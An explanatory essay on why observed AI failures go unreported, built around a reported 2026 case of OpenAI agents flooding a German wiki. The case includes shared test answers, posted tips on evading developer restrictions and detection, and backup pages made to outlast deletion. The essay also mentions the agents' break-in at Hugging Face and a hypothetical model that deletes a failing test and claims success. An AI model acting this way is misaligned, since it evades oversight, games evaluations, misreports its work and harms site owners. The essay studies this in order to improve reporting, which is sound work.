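# Why observed AI failures go unreported in open communities, and how to fix it

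## What it means for an AI failure to be seen but not reported

Many failures of AI systems happen in front of people who could report them to the developer or a public database but have no duty to, such as forum users, wiki editors and contributors to open-source projects. If nobody reports a failure, the developer may never learn of it, and the next people to encounter it get no warning. The events on a small German-language wiki in 2026 are a good place to start, partly because the obvious explanation for the silence there is probably wrong.

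### The DseWiki case

DseWiki (DeutschesSoftwareEntwicklerWiki) is a wiki for programmers on a server that Helmut Leitner runs in Graz, Austria. *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that it had grown to 2,640 pages since 2001. Anyone could edit it, but by 2026 hardly anyone did. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports about 20 edits in the previous decade.

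On May 24, 2026, AI agents began posting on the wiki. An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. These agents were working through timed rounds of look-up questions, many of them about public statistics. Later groups got the same questions as earlier ones, so they could use answers left on the wiki. The agents also posted advice on getting around their developer's restrictions and avoiding detection. They signed with more than 3,700 names, about half of which suggested a link to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, such as "OpenAIResearcher". About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

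Published totals differ because the sources counted different things. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, the researchers who investigated the case reported roughly 18,000 posts across six wikis, and Cornelißen found 13,403 DseWiki edits in the researchers' released data. Cornelißen counted about 4,584 pages that the agents created in a few weeks, far more than people had written in 25 years.

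A moderator first noticed the posts on June 2 (Business Today, 2026). Two weeks later the agents were making thousands of edits a week. The moderator spent tens of hours deleting pages one at a time, every evening for six weeks. At the peak, the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while about 400 new ones appeared. On June 19 one agent posted that the deletions seemed to run in alphabetical order, and agents set up backup pages with names beginning "ZZZ". On June 21, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco browsed the site as a person would. The editing stopped the next day. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the researchers concluded OpenAI staff had probably found out and shut the agents down. The moderator kept cleaning up for another five weeks.

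The public learned of it on September 4 from *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a Reuters article by Seetharaman and Satter, and from a report that outside researchers published the same day. The researchers, who included Cormac Slade Byrd and Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, had found the wiki in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agent activity. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and had kept quiet while they dealt with another breach, in July, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On September 5, OpenAI acknowledged the "wiki incident" and conceded that it had not disclosed it publicly, but did not say when it had learned of it. Leitner put a notice on the wiki's front page on September 4 saying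 that, because of heavy activity by AI agents, anyone who wanted to edit would now need a password from him.

Seetharaman and Satter, Business Today and Cornelißen do not say whether the moderator told anyone beyond the site. None of them quotes the moderator or mentions a message to OpenAI, Microsoft, a database or an authority, but none rules one out. It is also an inference that the moderator believed the posts were spam. "Spam" is Business Today's word, though it fits what the moderator did, since people delete spam and rarely write to anyone about it. It would have been a reasonable mistake. When more affected sites came to light, Reuters itself described the agents' behaviour as in some respects "closer to spam", as relayed by Cornelißen (2026) in *OpenAIs Agenten*. Leitner's notice does name AI agents, but he wrote it on the day the story broke, so it is not evidence of what anyone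 at the wiki understood in June. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's people came to the site on June 21 because of a message from the moderator, the company's own logs or something else.

### Unnoticed, unrecognised, unreported

The moderator noticed the agents' edits nine days after the first post and was deleting them by the hundred well before any researcher arrived. Press accounts obscured this. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, described the edits as undetected until late August, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026) described them as unnoticed for three months.

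Three different situations hide behind the word "undetected". Between May 24 and June 2, as far as anyone knows, no person had seen the posts at all. From June 2 the moderator saw them but quite possibly did not recognise them as the work of a misbehaving AI system. And from late June, if the researchers read the server logs correctly, people at OpenAI knew exactly what they were looking at and told nobody outside, or at least not the public. (The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, but would not say when; whether the law required one is a separate question.)

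The right remedy depends on why a failure went unreported. A cash reward for reports does nothing if nobody has seen the failure, and little if a moderator saw the pages but thinks they are junk. It might persuade someone who understands the failure but has more important things to do than write it up.

### Terms

A *failure* is behaviour of an AI system that its developer, a user or a bystander has good reason to count as wrong or harmful, such as an agent writing test answers on a stranger's website. A *flaw* is a lasting property of a system that can produce failures. For example, a model's tendency to pool answers with other copies of itself under time limits is a flaw, and it remains after a moderator has deleted every page. OpenAI drew a similar distinction in its statement of September 5, which said the company needed standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment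 properties". It used "misalignment" to mean behaviour that departs from what people intended. OpenAI had described such tendencies in its research publications, but it had no standard for disclosing a particular event on somebody else's website.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that someone can exploit to break a system's security. For example, if an email assistant obeys instructions hidden in incoming messages, a stranger can write a message that makes it forward the owner's private mail. Many AI flaws are not vulnerabilities. A chatbot that invents court rulings can do real damage to a lawyer who trusts it, but the flaw doesn't let anyone break into a system. The distinction matters because software companies designed their reporting channels largely for vulnerabilities.

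An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors AI incidents, classes the wiki episode as an incident because the agents harmed property and disrupted a virtual community (though it dates the events to 2024). A *near miss* is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose a coding agent tries to delete an open-source project's release files and a maintainer refuses the request. Because nothing is broken, there is nothing to repair and little to remind anyone that the attempt might be worth reporting.

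An *open community* is a group that anyone can join or read, whose members have no assigned duty to report what they see. DseWiki was one until September 4. A public forum where people compare AI models they have downloaded is another. Moderators don't fit this definition perfectly, because they have taken on a duty to keep the site in order. But that duty doesn't include telling an AI company in another country what its products are doing.

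An *observer* is a person who has seen a failure and could report it. A *report* is an account of a failure sent to a *recipient*, someone able to act on it or record it. An email to OpenAI with a link to the wiki's edit history would have been a report, but a complaint about bots in a chat thread is not, however many people read it. The recipient can also be a public catalogue such as the AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit a case. Its entry on the wiki, *Incident 1668* (2026), links to two news articles and a statement by OpenAI but lists nothing from anyone who saw the posts in June.

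### From event to usable report

For an event to end in a report that someone can use, six things have to happen.

1. Someone notices the behaviour, or the traces it leaves.
2. That person recognises it as a failure of an AI system, and not as vandalism, advertising or an ordinary bug.
3. The person feels responsible for telling someone.
4. The person finds a recipient.
5. The person bears the cost, which may include the time to gather evidence, the risk of looking foolish and the fear of legal trouble.
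6. The recipient reads the report, understands it and acts on it or records it.

People do not always go through these steps in order. Someone who does not know whom to tell may never consider whether they are responsible for reporting. But failing at any step stops the report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten people who notice a failure recognise it as one, and that nine in ten get through each of the other five steps. About 6% of events then end in a usable report. Removing the burden of reporting raises the share to about 6.6%, while teaching half of all observers to recognise what they are seeing raises it to about 30%. Anyone choosing a remedy therefore needs to know which step most often stops reports.

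People on DseWiki noticed the posts. They most likely failed to recognize them as an AI failure, though the evidence is mixed. The posts had OpenAI's name in their signatures and referred to their authors as agents, which a person opening a hundred of them a day could hardly have missed. But anyone can sign a post with any name, and a page of half-intelligible notes about wage data and countdown timers looks much like the output of a broken spam program.

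If the moderator did recognise the posts for what they were, the next possible explanation is that there was no obvious place to report them. OpenAI later said it had no standard for reporting this kind of behaviour, and neither did the rest of the industry. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, but people have to know it exists. The effort of writing a report is a weaker explanation, because the moderator spent tens of hours deleting pages and an email would have taken a fraction of that time. Still, someone who expected no answer might have thought even an email was wasted effort.

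The case does not fit *diffusion of responsibility*, the explanation many people think of first, in which each person feels less duty to act because others could act instead. The theory is about groups, and DseWiki barely had one. Nolan writes of moderators in the plural, but the other accounts describe only one, on a site that had seen two edits a year. That moderator also did act, at length and alone. The theory could still apply if the moderator saw OpenAI's name and assumed that the company already knew, but nobody has produced any evidence of this.

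The theory does no better beyond DseWiki. The agents had also posted on PublicTestWiki, Uncyclopedia and Texteditors.org, and the volunteers who took up the search after publication, described in Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), soon found traces on more than 20 further sites. So there may have been dozens of potential observers. But people hand responsibility to others only if they believe that others are watching too, and the operator of a university's link shortener had no reason to think that the people running a wiki in Graz were seeing the same thing. Each of them saw only a fragment of the activity, which made it hard to recognise.

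OpenAI stayed silent for yet another reason. Its staff noticed and recognised the behaviour but, by the company's account, classified it as research, which it publishes in due course. OpenAI treated the Hugging Face breach as a security matter and disclosed it the day after its usual response process began.

 

Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to search more widely for such activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. Whatever happened inside the company, the label seems to have determined how the case was routed, as "spam" may have done for the moderator.

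Victims who had a clearer label for what had happened to them behaved differently. According to thezvi's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, Hugging Face had already reported its breach to the authorities by the time OpenAI came forward. In October, the operators of Wikipedia found signs that OpenAI's agents had edited entries and driven up traffic, and openly criticised the company, according to WinFuture's *KI-Agenten außer Kontrolle* (2026). Both comparisons are imperfect, because a break-in is easier to recognise than a flood of odd pages, and the DseWiki story had been in the news for a month by October.

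An early report could have stopped the agents sooner. If the researchers are right about the server logs, the agents stopped within about a day after people from OpenAI visited the site. A message on June 2 might have brought that visit forward by up to 19 days, and the heaviest posting came during those days.

### The argument in premises

DseWiki had a lone moderator and no crowd, so we cannot tell from it why failures go unreported in larger communities, which do have crowds. The usual argument for reform is about how such crowds behave, and each part of it needs its own evidence.

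1. *Many people observe AI failures.* They must also recognise them as such. A thousand people who each delete some strange text are not a thousand potential reporters.
2. *Each observer would rather that another reported.* This supposes that a report costs its sender something, that everyone shares the benefit, and that each observer believes there are others who could send it.
3. *So observers send too few reports.* The step is less secure than it looks. One good report may be all a developer needs, and a large crowd may contain one person willing to write it.
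4. *So changing costs, rewards, duties or roles will produce more useful reports.* Incident databases can make a recipient easier to find, bug bounties pay for reports, mandatory reporting imposes a duty, and a designated reporter has the task as a role. All four could raise the number of reports without raising the number of useful ones, and a community whose members mistake AI failures for spam would need something else first.

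## How many failures never reach a report

Nobody knows what share of observed AI failures are reported. Developers and people who run databases can count the reports they receive, but not the failures that people see and don't report. The number of reports can also mislead. If a forum's members send twice as many this year as last, the models may be failing more often, or the members may have become more willing to report.

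A reporting rate depends on which failures are counted in the denominator. In an invented example, a model fails 1,000 times in front of a community's members, who notice 300 of the failures, recognise 60 as AI failures and report six. They have reported 0.6% of all failures, 2% of those they noticed and 10% of those they recognised. The last rate is the relevant one for whether people keep quiet about what they know, since the other two are low mostly because members didn't notice or recognise the failures. The closest studies of AI don't measure that rate.

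### Failures that draw no reaction

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to count failures in ordinary conversations. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access in exchange for the release of their chats without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof removed immediate refusals and explicit or adversarial material from the English-language chats, then drew 100,000 of the rest at random. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, labelled each one.

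The model found a failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign of a problem. These "invisible" failures are typically confident wrong answers that the user accepts, or competent answers to a question the user didn't ask. In 12% of the conversations with a failure, the user reacted, for example by correcting the chatbot or repeating the request. In the other 9%, the user caught some problems and missed others.

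The label lumps together people who never noticed a failure and people who noticed and let it go. In the most common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call "the walkaway", the conversation stops with the user's problem unsolved. The transcript looks the same whether the user left satisfied or in disgust. It also doesn't directly show whether the user reported the failure to anyone else, since an objection in the chat isn't a report, and a user who left without objecting may still have written to OpenAI.

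Very short chats also account for a good deal of the 79%. In 63% of the sample (coincidentally the same figure as the failure rate), the user sent only one message. A user who never writes again can't object in the chat, so a failure there is invisible almost by definition. Among conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share was 50%. That figure better reflects how often people let a failure pass when they could object, although people with a complaint may also be more likely to keep writing.

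The reliability of the AI labels is less certain. Potts and Sudhof had a second model, GPT-5.4, label 10,000 of the conversations, and the two models agreed 94% of the time on whether a chat had failed and how visibly. But both worked from the same summary of tags instead of the chat itself, which made agreement easier. Three models had assigned those tags to mark signals such as factual errors or user frustration. When the two annotators judged from the transcripts alone, agreement fell to 86%, and Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, fell from 0.84 to 0.62. Even when the models agree, both may be wrong. For instance, they may judge an answer more strictly than the person who asked for it, which would inflate both the failure rate and the share of failures labeled invisible.

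The chatbots in WildChat are also old, so Potts and Sudhof had four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, answer the prompts from 2,000 of the single-message chats. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. The real drop may be smaller, because Opus 4.6 was now grading its own answers as well as the other new models' answers, and a model has trouble spotting mistakes that it would make itself. Most of the remaining failures again counted as invisible, but this tells us very little because no user saw the new answers or could react to them.

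### Who is able to report

*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, suggests that the people who catch failures are a small and unusual group. Potts and Sudhof labelled 26,958 chats from a larger release of WildChat, about 1,000 for each month from May 2023 to July 2025. Another AI model rated how skilfully each user worked with the chatbot, from minimal to high "fluency". The main analysis used 20,969 of the chats, leaving out two odd clusters, one built on a viral recipe for writing image prompts and one that seems to have come from a bot in a gaming group.

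Among the least fluent users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% among the most fluent. The most fluent users also ran into failures in more of their chats, 64% compared with 24%, partly because they attempted harder tasks. So about 50 in every 100 chats by the most fluent users contained a failure that the user reacted to, compared with three or four in every 100 by the least fluent.

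Part of this gap comes from how fluency was measured. The rating model rated fluency from the same transcripts, counting critical checking of answers as a sign of skill and passive acceptance as a sign of its absence. A user who objects to a wrong answer therefore both gets a higher fluency rating and makes the failure visible. We can't determine from the study how much better a skilled user would be at catching a given error.

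Still, even a much smaller gap would matter, because highly fluent users were rare throughout the period. If only people who notice a wrong answer can report it, there are far fewer potential reporters than users. Their reports will also lean towards the failures that skilled people encounter on difficult tasks. For example, a beginner who accepts a wrong drug dose from a chatbot is unlikely to tell anyone, and an expert who would have caught the error may never ask the question.

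Members of open communities are probably better at noticing failures than WildChat's users. People who compare models on a forum or maintain a software project tend to know what a wrong answer looks like, and errors in code are often obvious because the code doesn't run. Of the ten most common subjects in the 100,000 chats, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. Members of a general-interest wiki or a hobby forum may not have these advantages.

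### Incidents that companies left out of their filings

Chat transcripts can show, at best, whether a user noticed something. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) examined whether companies told their investors about AI failures that were already public. They matched 307 of the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated 2019 to 2026 to 21 companies listed in the United States. They then searched the annual, quarterly and special-event reports each company filed with the securities regulator in the 12 months after the incident.

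The companies specifically identified the incident in four of the 307 cases (1.3%). In three more, they disclosed a lawsuit or other legal consequence without really describing what had happened, so at most seven cases (2.3%) were disclosed. For 278 incidents, the filings had only general language about the same sort of technology or harm, and for 22 they had nothing related. The incidents that did appear mostly involved a large cost or a formal proceeding. Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million from its self-driving unit, Cruise.

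The figure "4 of 307" is easy to overinterpret. Chincholikar and Chawla do not suggest that any company broke securities law, where the test is whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important. Alphabet accounted for 86 of the incidents and Meta for 81, and few single incidents are big enough to matter to investors in companies of that size.

The 307 incidents are also unusual because the database relies on news coverage, so each had already attracted attention. The record also had to name a company that the researchers could trace to a US listing. They dropped 398 incidents because the record named no identifiable firm, and 243 because the firm was privately owned. A chatbot error that one forum member noticed and forgot about could not have been included. The 1.3% therefore describes what companies tell investors about failures that others have already publicised,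 not how often observers report what they see.

The method is still useful. An investigator starts with a list of events that does not depend on the reporting channel, then counts how many of them were reported there. Medical researchers have worked this way for decades.

### Reporting rates in medicine

Doctors and other health workers can report suspected drug side effects to local or national authorities. To find out how many go unreported, researchers search for side effects more thoroughly, such as in patients' records, and check which ones the authorities heard about. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the side effects had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

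Most serious reactions also went unreported. Across 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median under-reporting rate was still 85%. In the general practice studies that gave separate figures, under-reporting was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, it was 95% even for the more serious ones.

The best account of where reports get lost is *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). The investigators randomly sampled 780 elderly or disabled patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme, who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and coders screened the patients' records for possible harm, and physicians then reviewed the 420 cases they flagged. The physicians found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The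 investigators described each event to the hospital where it happened and asked whether staff had reported it internally. Hospitals answered for 293 events, of which staff had reported 40 (14%). Staff had reported two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient.

All 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system, so staff had somewhere to report. For 62% of the events, administrators thought that staff had not seen them as something to report, often because no one had made an obvious mistake or because the harm was a familiar side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Reporting all of those would have raised the rate from 14% to only 38%. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, as hospitals train them to do, but only one of 17 events involving catheters. Investigators interviewed administrators at 34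 hospitals, and none of those hospitals kept a list of what staff had to report.

These explanations come from administrators looking back about two years later, and nobody asked the nurses and doctors. The hospitals may also have failed to find some old reports. But the pattern fits the most likely interpretation of the DseWiki case, which is that people mostly stayed silent about events they didn't think of as reportable.

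Reporting rates were even lower in other comparisons. In a Dutch study, *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, health workers had reported 2% of the harmful events that reviewers found in patients' files. In *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients*, a search of records for 21 warning signs found side effects at 37 times the rate of voluntary reporting.

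The Dutch study also shows that an independent count can miss problems. Reviewers found harmful events in the files of 441 patients, while staff or patients had filed reports, complaints or claims about 348. Only 16 patients were on both lists. Some of the 332 who were only on the second list had probably complained about things that don't count as medical harm, such as rudeness or delay. But they or their carers had thought something was serious enough to write down, and the record review had missed it.

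HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a 2025 report, used a broader definition of capture than the inspector general's earlier work. It counted an event as captured if any of the hospital's surveillance systems had picked it up, including systems that don't depend on a person deciding to report. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals captured 94 of 266 events (35%) and missed 49%, and the remaining 16% were unclear. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time monitoring flagged 40%. The rise from the earlier 14% is therefore little evidence that staff had become more willing to report.

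I would not apply any of these percentages to AI. Hospital staff are trained, have a reporting system at hand, and work for an employer who wants them to use it, which suggests that forum members report less often. But forum members could be more willing to report a chatbot's failure because, unlike a nurse reporting an error, they usually don't risk accusing a colleague.

### How to measure the rate for AI

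The hospital method would work on a public forum. Researchers could take the archive for a past month, have experts pick out the threads that show an AI failure, and ask developers and incident databases whether anyone had reported each one. The DseWiki agents also left traces on 20 or so other sites. Researchers could ask the operators of those sites when they noticed the posts, what they thought the posts were, and whom they told. Twenty answers would give only a rough reporting rate, but they would show at which step each report was lost.

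An archive has no record of failures that members saw but never mentioned. To count those, researchers could plant failures. Suppose an open-source project has a help bot on its forum. With the maintainers' agreement, researchers have the bot give 200 answers over several months, each citing a different nonexistent manual page. Members know that a test will happen that year, but not when or in what form. The invented page names let the bot's developer match each incoming report to a planted answer and keep it out of the real records. Server logs show how many people opened each thread. Afterwards, a short questionnaire asks readers whether they noticed the error, whether they attributed it to the AI and what they did about it. The researchers would then have all three denominators, which are the failures that occurred, those that someone noticed and those that someone recognised as the AI's.

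If members reported ten of the 200, the reporting rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.4% to 9%. If they also reported 12 citations that the bot had really invented during those months, dividing by the 5% rate would give an estimate of about 240 real failures, with a range of about 130 to 500.

The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Researchers will be tempted to plant blatant errors because nobody can dispute that they are failures, but this would raise the reporting rate. Telling members about the test would also raise it if they then read more carefully. Planting a failure that does serious harm would be unethical, so the rate for the worst failures would have to come from records, as it does in hospitals.

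Researchers who plant failures can also test why people don't report them. They could put a "report this answer" link under a random half of the planted answers to see how much the effort of finding a recipient matters. They could also vary the number of other readers that each thread displays. The hospital administrators suspected that some staff had stayed silent because they assumed a colleague would report the event, but they had no way to check. If forum members reported less often when a thread showed 500 other readers than when it showed two, that would be direct evidence that they make the same assumption.

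## Diffusion of responsibility

The assumption that somebody else will report a failure is only one part of diffusion of responsibility. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, gave three reasons why responsibility might diffuse among witnesses. Witnesses share the duty to help, so none of them carries all of it. They also share the blame if nobody helps. And if they can't see what the others are doing, each can suppose that someone has already acted.

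A related term, the *bystander effect*, describes only behaviour: a person is less likely to help when others are present. Diffusion of responsibility is one of several explanations. Suppose a member of a forum posts a log in which a coding model, asked to fix a failing test, deleted the test and reported that everything passed. The page shows that 500 people have read the thread, but none of them has told the developer. One reader found the log alarming but assumed that one of the other 499 had reported it, which is diffusion. Another saw a dozen joking replies and decided that the problem wasn't serious, although the people joking may have been uneasy too. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*, in which other people's calm makes an event look harmless. A third reader was fairly sure that the model had misbehaved, but was afraid of looking foolish on the developer's public bug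 tracker if the cause turned out to be a wrong setting. A fourth understood the failure but didn't care, because they had switched to another model the week before.

A reader who expected one of the other 499 to report the failure might have reported it if the view counter had shown 1. Someone who took the failure lightly because others joked about it needs to hear that deleting tests is serious, and someone afraid of embarrassment needs a private way to report. A reader who doesn't care might report if paid.

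### The seizure experiment

The 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 people supposedly watched without helping, inspired Darley and Latané's experiment. The experiment's findings don't depend on that story, which was badly wrong. According to Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior*, police records showed that some people did try to call for help, and in 2016 the *New York Times* said its own report had "grossly exaggerated" the number of witnesses.

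Darley and Latané recruited 72 students at New York University for what they described as a discussion of personal problems. Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom that carried one voice at a time. The other voices were recordings. In one, a young man mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. His microphone cut out after about two minutes. Some students believed that only they could hear him, while others believed that one or four more people were listening. The researchers timed how long each student took to come out and alert an assistant at the end of the corridor. The main comparison used 52 of the students, all women.

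| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported before the microphone cut out | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

When the researchers ended the session after six minutes, every student who thought she was alone had reported, but only 62% of those who thought four others were listening had.

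The groups were small (31% is four students out of 13), but the design addresses most rival explanations. The students couldn't hear how anyone else was reacting, so nobody's calm could mislead them. They weren't indifferent either, since many who had stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the young man was all right. Some worried about overreacting, but that worry should have been much the same in every group, because the other supposed listeners couldn't see who left the room.

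Afterwards, students in the larger groups said they had known others were listening but that it had made no difference, although the response times show that it had. So if researchers ask forum members why they didn't report a failure, few may mention the other readers, even if those readers were the reason.

The students' task was also unusually close to reporting an AI failure. Darley and Latané distinguished direct help, such as breaking up a fight, from "reportorial" help, which means telling someone qualified to deal with the problem. The students' task was reportorial. But the students had someone to tell sitting a few steps away, whereas a forum member may not know whom to tell.

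### Five steps to helping

Psychologists often divide helping into five steps: noticing the event, recognising what it is, feeling responsible, working out whether one is able to help, and deciding to act. The first three are also the first three steps towards a report. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (Ng and Clifton, 2026) matches the five steps to the causes of inaction. Ambiguity and pluralistic ignorance make it harder to recognise what the event is, and diffusion weakens the sense of responsibility. A lack of skill matters at the fourth step, and fear of embarrassment at the last.

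Diffusion of responsibility therefore affects only people who have recognised that something is wrong. The moderator of DseWiki would not have wondered whose job it was to report an AI failure if the agents' posts had looked like spam.

Ng and Clifton also show that a bystander effect can arise without diffusion of responsibility. In their mathematical model, a witness weighs the pride of helping and being thanked against the embarrassment of helping and meeting disapproval. If each of *N* people has a probability *r* of disapproving, the chance that at least one disapproves is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. A witness who finds embarrassment twice as painful as pride is pleasant acts only if that chance is below one third. If *r* = 0.12, the chance is 32% with three witnesses, so the witness acts, but 40% with four, so the witness does nothing. Helping therefore falls as the crowd grows, even if everyone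 feels fully responsible. Ng and Clifton found that this pattern fitted a collection of 42 studies, so a fall in helping doesn't by itself show that responsibility has diffused.

### When the effect shrinks or reverses

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from experiments with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The effect was weaker when the situation looked dangerous, when a perpetrator was present and when helping carried a physical risk. Fischer and colleagues suggest this is because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and find it more upsetting, and because other bystanders can offer physical support.

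The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes an experiment in which a man turned violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. *The Positive Bystander Effect* (Fischer and Greitemeyer, 2013) reports that the effect can even reverse, with people helping more in the presence of passive bystanders when they expected serious consequences.

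Few of these mitigating conditions apply to a forum thread about a misbehaving model. Usually nobody is in visible danger, and another reader can't offer physical support. The meta-analysis also found a stronger effect when the other bystanders were strangers, and when they were present only virtually rather than real people free to react. If AI failures follow the general pattern, we should expect a large bystander effect in open communities.

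### Why a crowd can still produce a report

For a developer, whether anyone reports a failure matters more than whether a particular reader does. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) examined the equivalent question for street violence, using security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious assaults. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would help by about 10%.

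Philpot and colleagues defined helping broadly enough to include a calming gesture. The cameras covered city centres full of bars, and the conflicts were open, which made them easier to recognise than a misleading answer from a chatbot. The study also did not test whether each person was less likely to help in a larger crowd, which could have been true in all 219 conflicts without contradicting its result.

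If each of *n* observers independently acts with probability *p*, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. In the seizure experiment, 85% of lone listeners reported the seizure before the microphone cut out. For two listeners at 62% each, the formula gives an 86% chance that at least one reports in that time, and for five listeners at 31% each it gives 84%. The young man's chance of help barely changed, although each student was almost two thirds less likely to report in a group of five than alone.

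The seizure victim would have waited longer for help from a group than from a lone listener. Darley and Latané calculated that by 45 seconds into the seizure, a lone listener would have helped about half the time, while no one in a group of five would have helped yet. A delay of a few minutes in receiving a failure report would rarely matter to a developer.

The larger the crowd, the further each person's willingness to report can fall before the developer becomes less likely to hear about a failure than with a single witness. Suppose, to invent a figure, that a lone witness would report a model deleting a test 10% of the time. With 500 readers, the developer is just as likely to hear about it if each reader's chance of reporting it is about one in 4,700. Whether willingness would really fall that far is a question for game theory. But Philpot and colleagues cite Stalder's (2008) reanalysis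 of older experiments, which found that victims were more likely to get help from larger groups when bystanders knew of one another but couldn't see each other.

The formula holds only if people decide independently. If all 500 readers have seen the same jokes, or none of them can find an address to write to, they will tend to stay silent together, and the chance of a report will be lower than the formula predicts. The formula also gives only the chance of at least one report, and one may not be enough. Maddy Miller, who develops WorldEdit, an open-source add-on for the game Minecraft, writes in *Pride & Bug Reports* that fixing a bug sometimes takes details from several users, because the problem appears only under certain conditions. AI models often answer the same prompt differently each time, so their developers may need even more examples.

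### Requests and flags online

Barron and Yechiam (2002) e-mailed people to ask whether a university had a biology faculty. People who were the only addressee replied more often, and more helpfully, than those who saw four other addressees.

*Electronic Helping Behavior* (Blair, Thompson and Wuensch, 2005) describes that experiment and an earlier study of chat rooms by Markey (2000). Over 30 days, a research assistant entered 400 chat rooms with two to 19 other people in them and asked how to look up a user's profile. The more people were present, the longer help took to arrive. When the assistant addressed one person by name, this relationship nearly disappeared. However, Markey didn't assign the chat rooms at random, and people in crowded rooms may answer more slowly for other reasons, such as having more messages to read.

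Blair and colleagues e-mailed 400 graduate students a request, supposedly from a fellow student, for the address of the university library's website. They randomly varied whether the message appeared to go to the recipient alone or also to one, 14 or 49 others. Of the students who saw at most one other recipient, 36% replied, compared with 14% of those who saw 14 or 49 others. Adding one other recipient made no detectable difference, and adding 49 reduced replies no more than adding 14 did.

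Forsyth and two co-authors (2002) found a different pattern when they asked people in groups of two to eight to divide up responsibility for a shared task. Each person's share shrank roughly in proportion to the size of the group. Even with the lower reply rate, a request to 15 people has about a 90% chance of getting at least one answer by the formula above, compared with 36% for a request to one person.

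An e-mail survey by Lewis and others (2004), which Blair and colleagues also describe, found no difference in response rates between people who saw no other recipients and people who saw up to 49. This is probably because people know that surveys go to many recipients, so they assume there are others even when they see none. Similarly, someone who sees a popular chatbot fail in a private conversation could assume that others have seen the same failure, because they know that millions of people use it.

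Flagging abuse on social media resembles reporting an AI failure because both involve telling a third party. Dominic DiFranzo and colleagues at Cornell University (2018) built a simulated social network for food photos and showed nearly 300 people four bullying messages on it. According to a university press release on Newswise, some users saw the size of their audience and notices that the site alerted others whenever they read a post. These users were more likely to flag the bullying because they felt accountable and personally responsible. So a visible audience can increase reporting if its members are watching the observer. The release doesn't separate the effects of the two features, so either could account for most of the increase.

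*Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (Kwak, Blackburn and Han, 2015) studied nearly 11 million reports by players of the game League of Legends, who could report others with a button after each match. Matches with at least one report drew 1.8 on average, although either four or nine other players had been exposed to the behaviour. The data left out matches with no reports, so they can't show how often everyone stayed silent. They also can't show whether larger groups report less, since the usual match has ten players.

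When a player wrote "report" in the chat that both teams could see, the odds that opponents would report someone for sabotaging their own team were 16 times higher, even though the sabotage had helped the opponents. Kwak and colleagues conclude that explicit requests for help neutralise the bystander effect. But players probably ask for reports when the behaviour is especially bad, which would raise the number of reports anyway. A request also both assigns responsibility and tells other players that what they saw was an offence, so it could work just as well against pluralistic ignorance.

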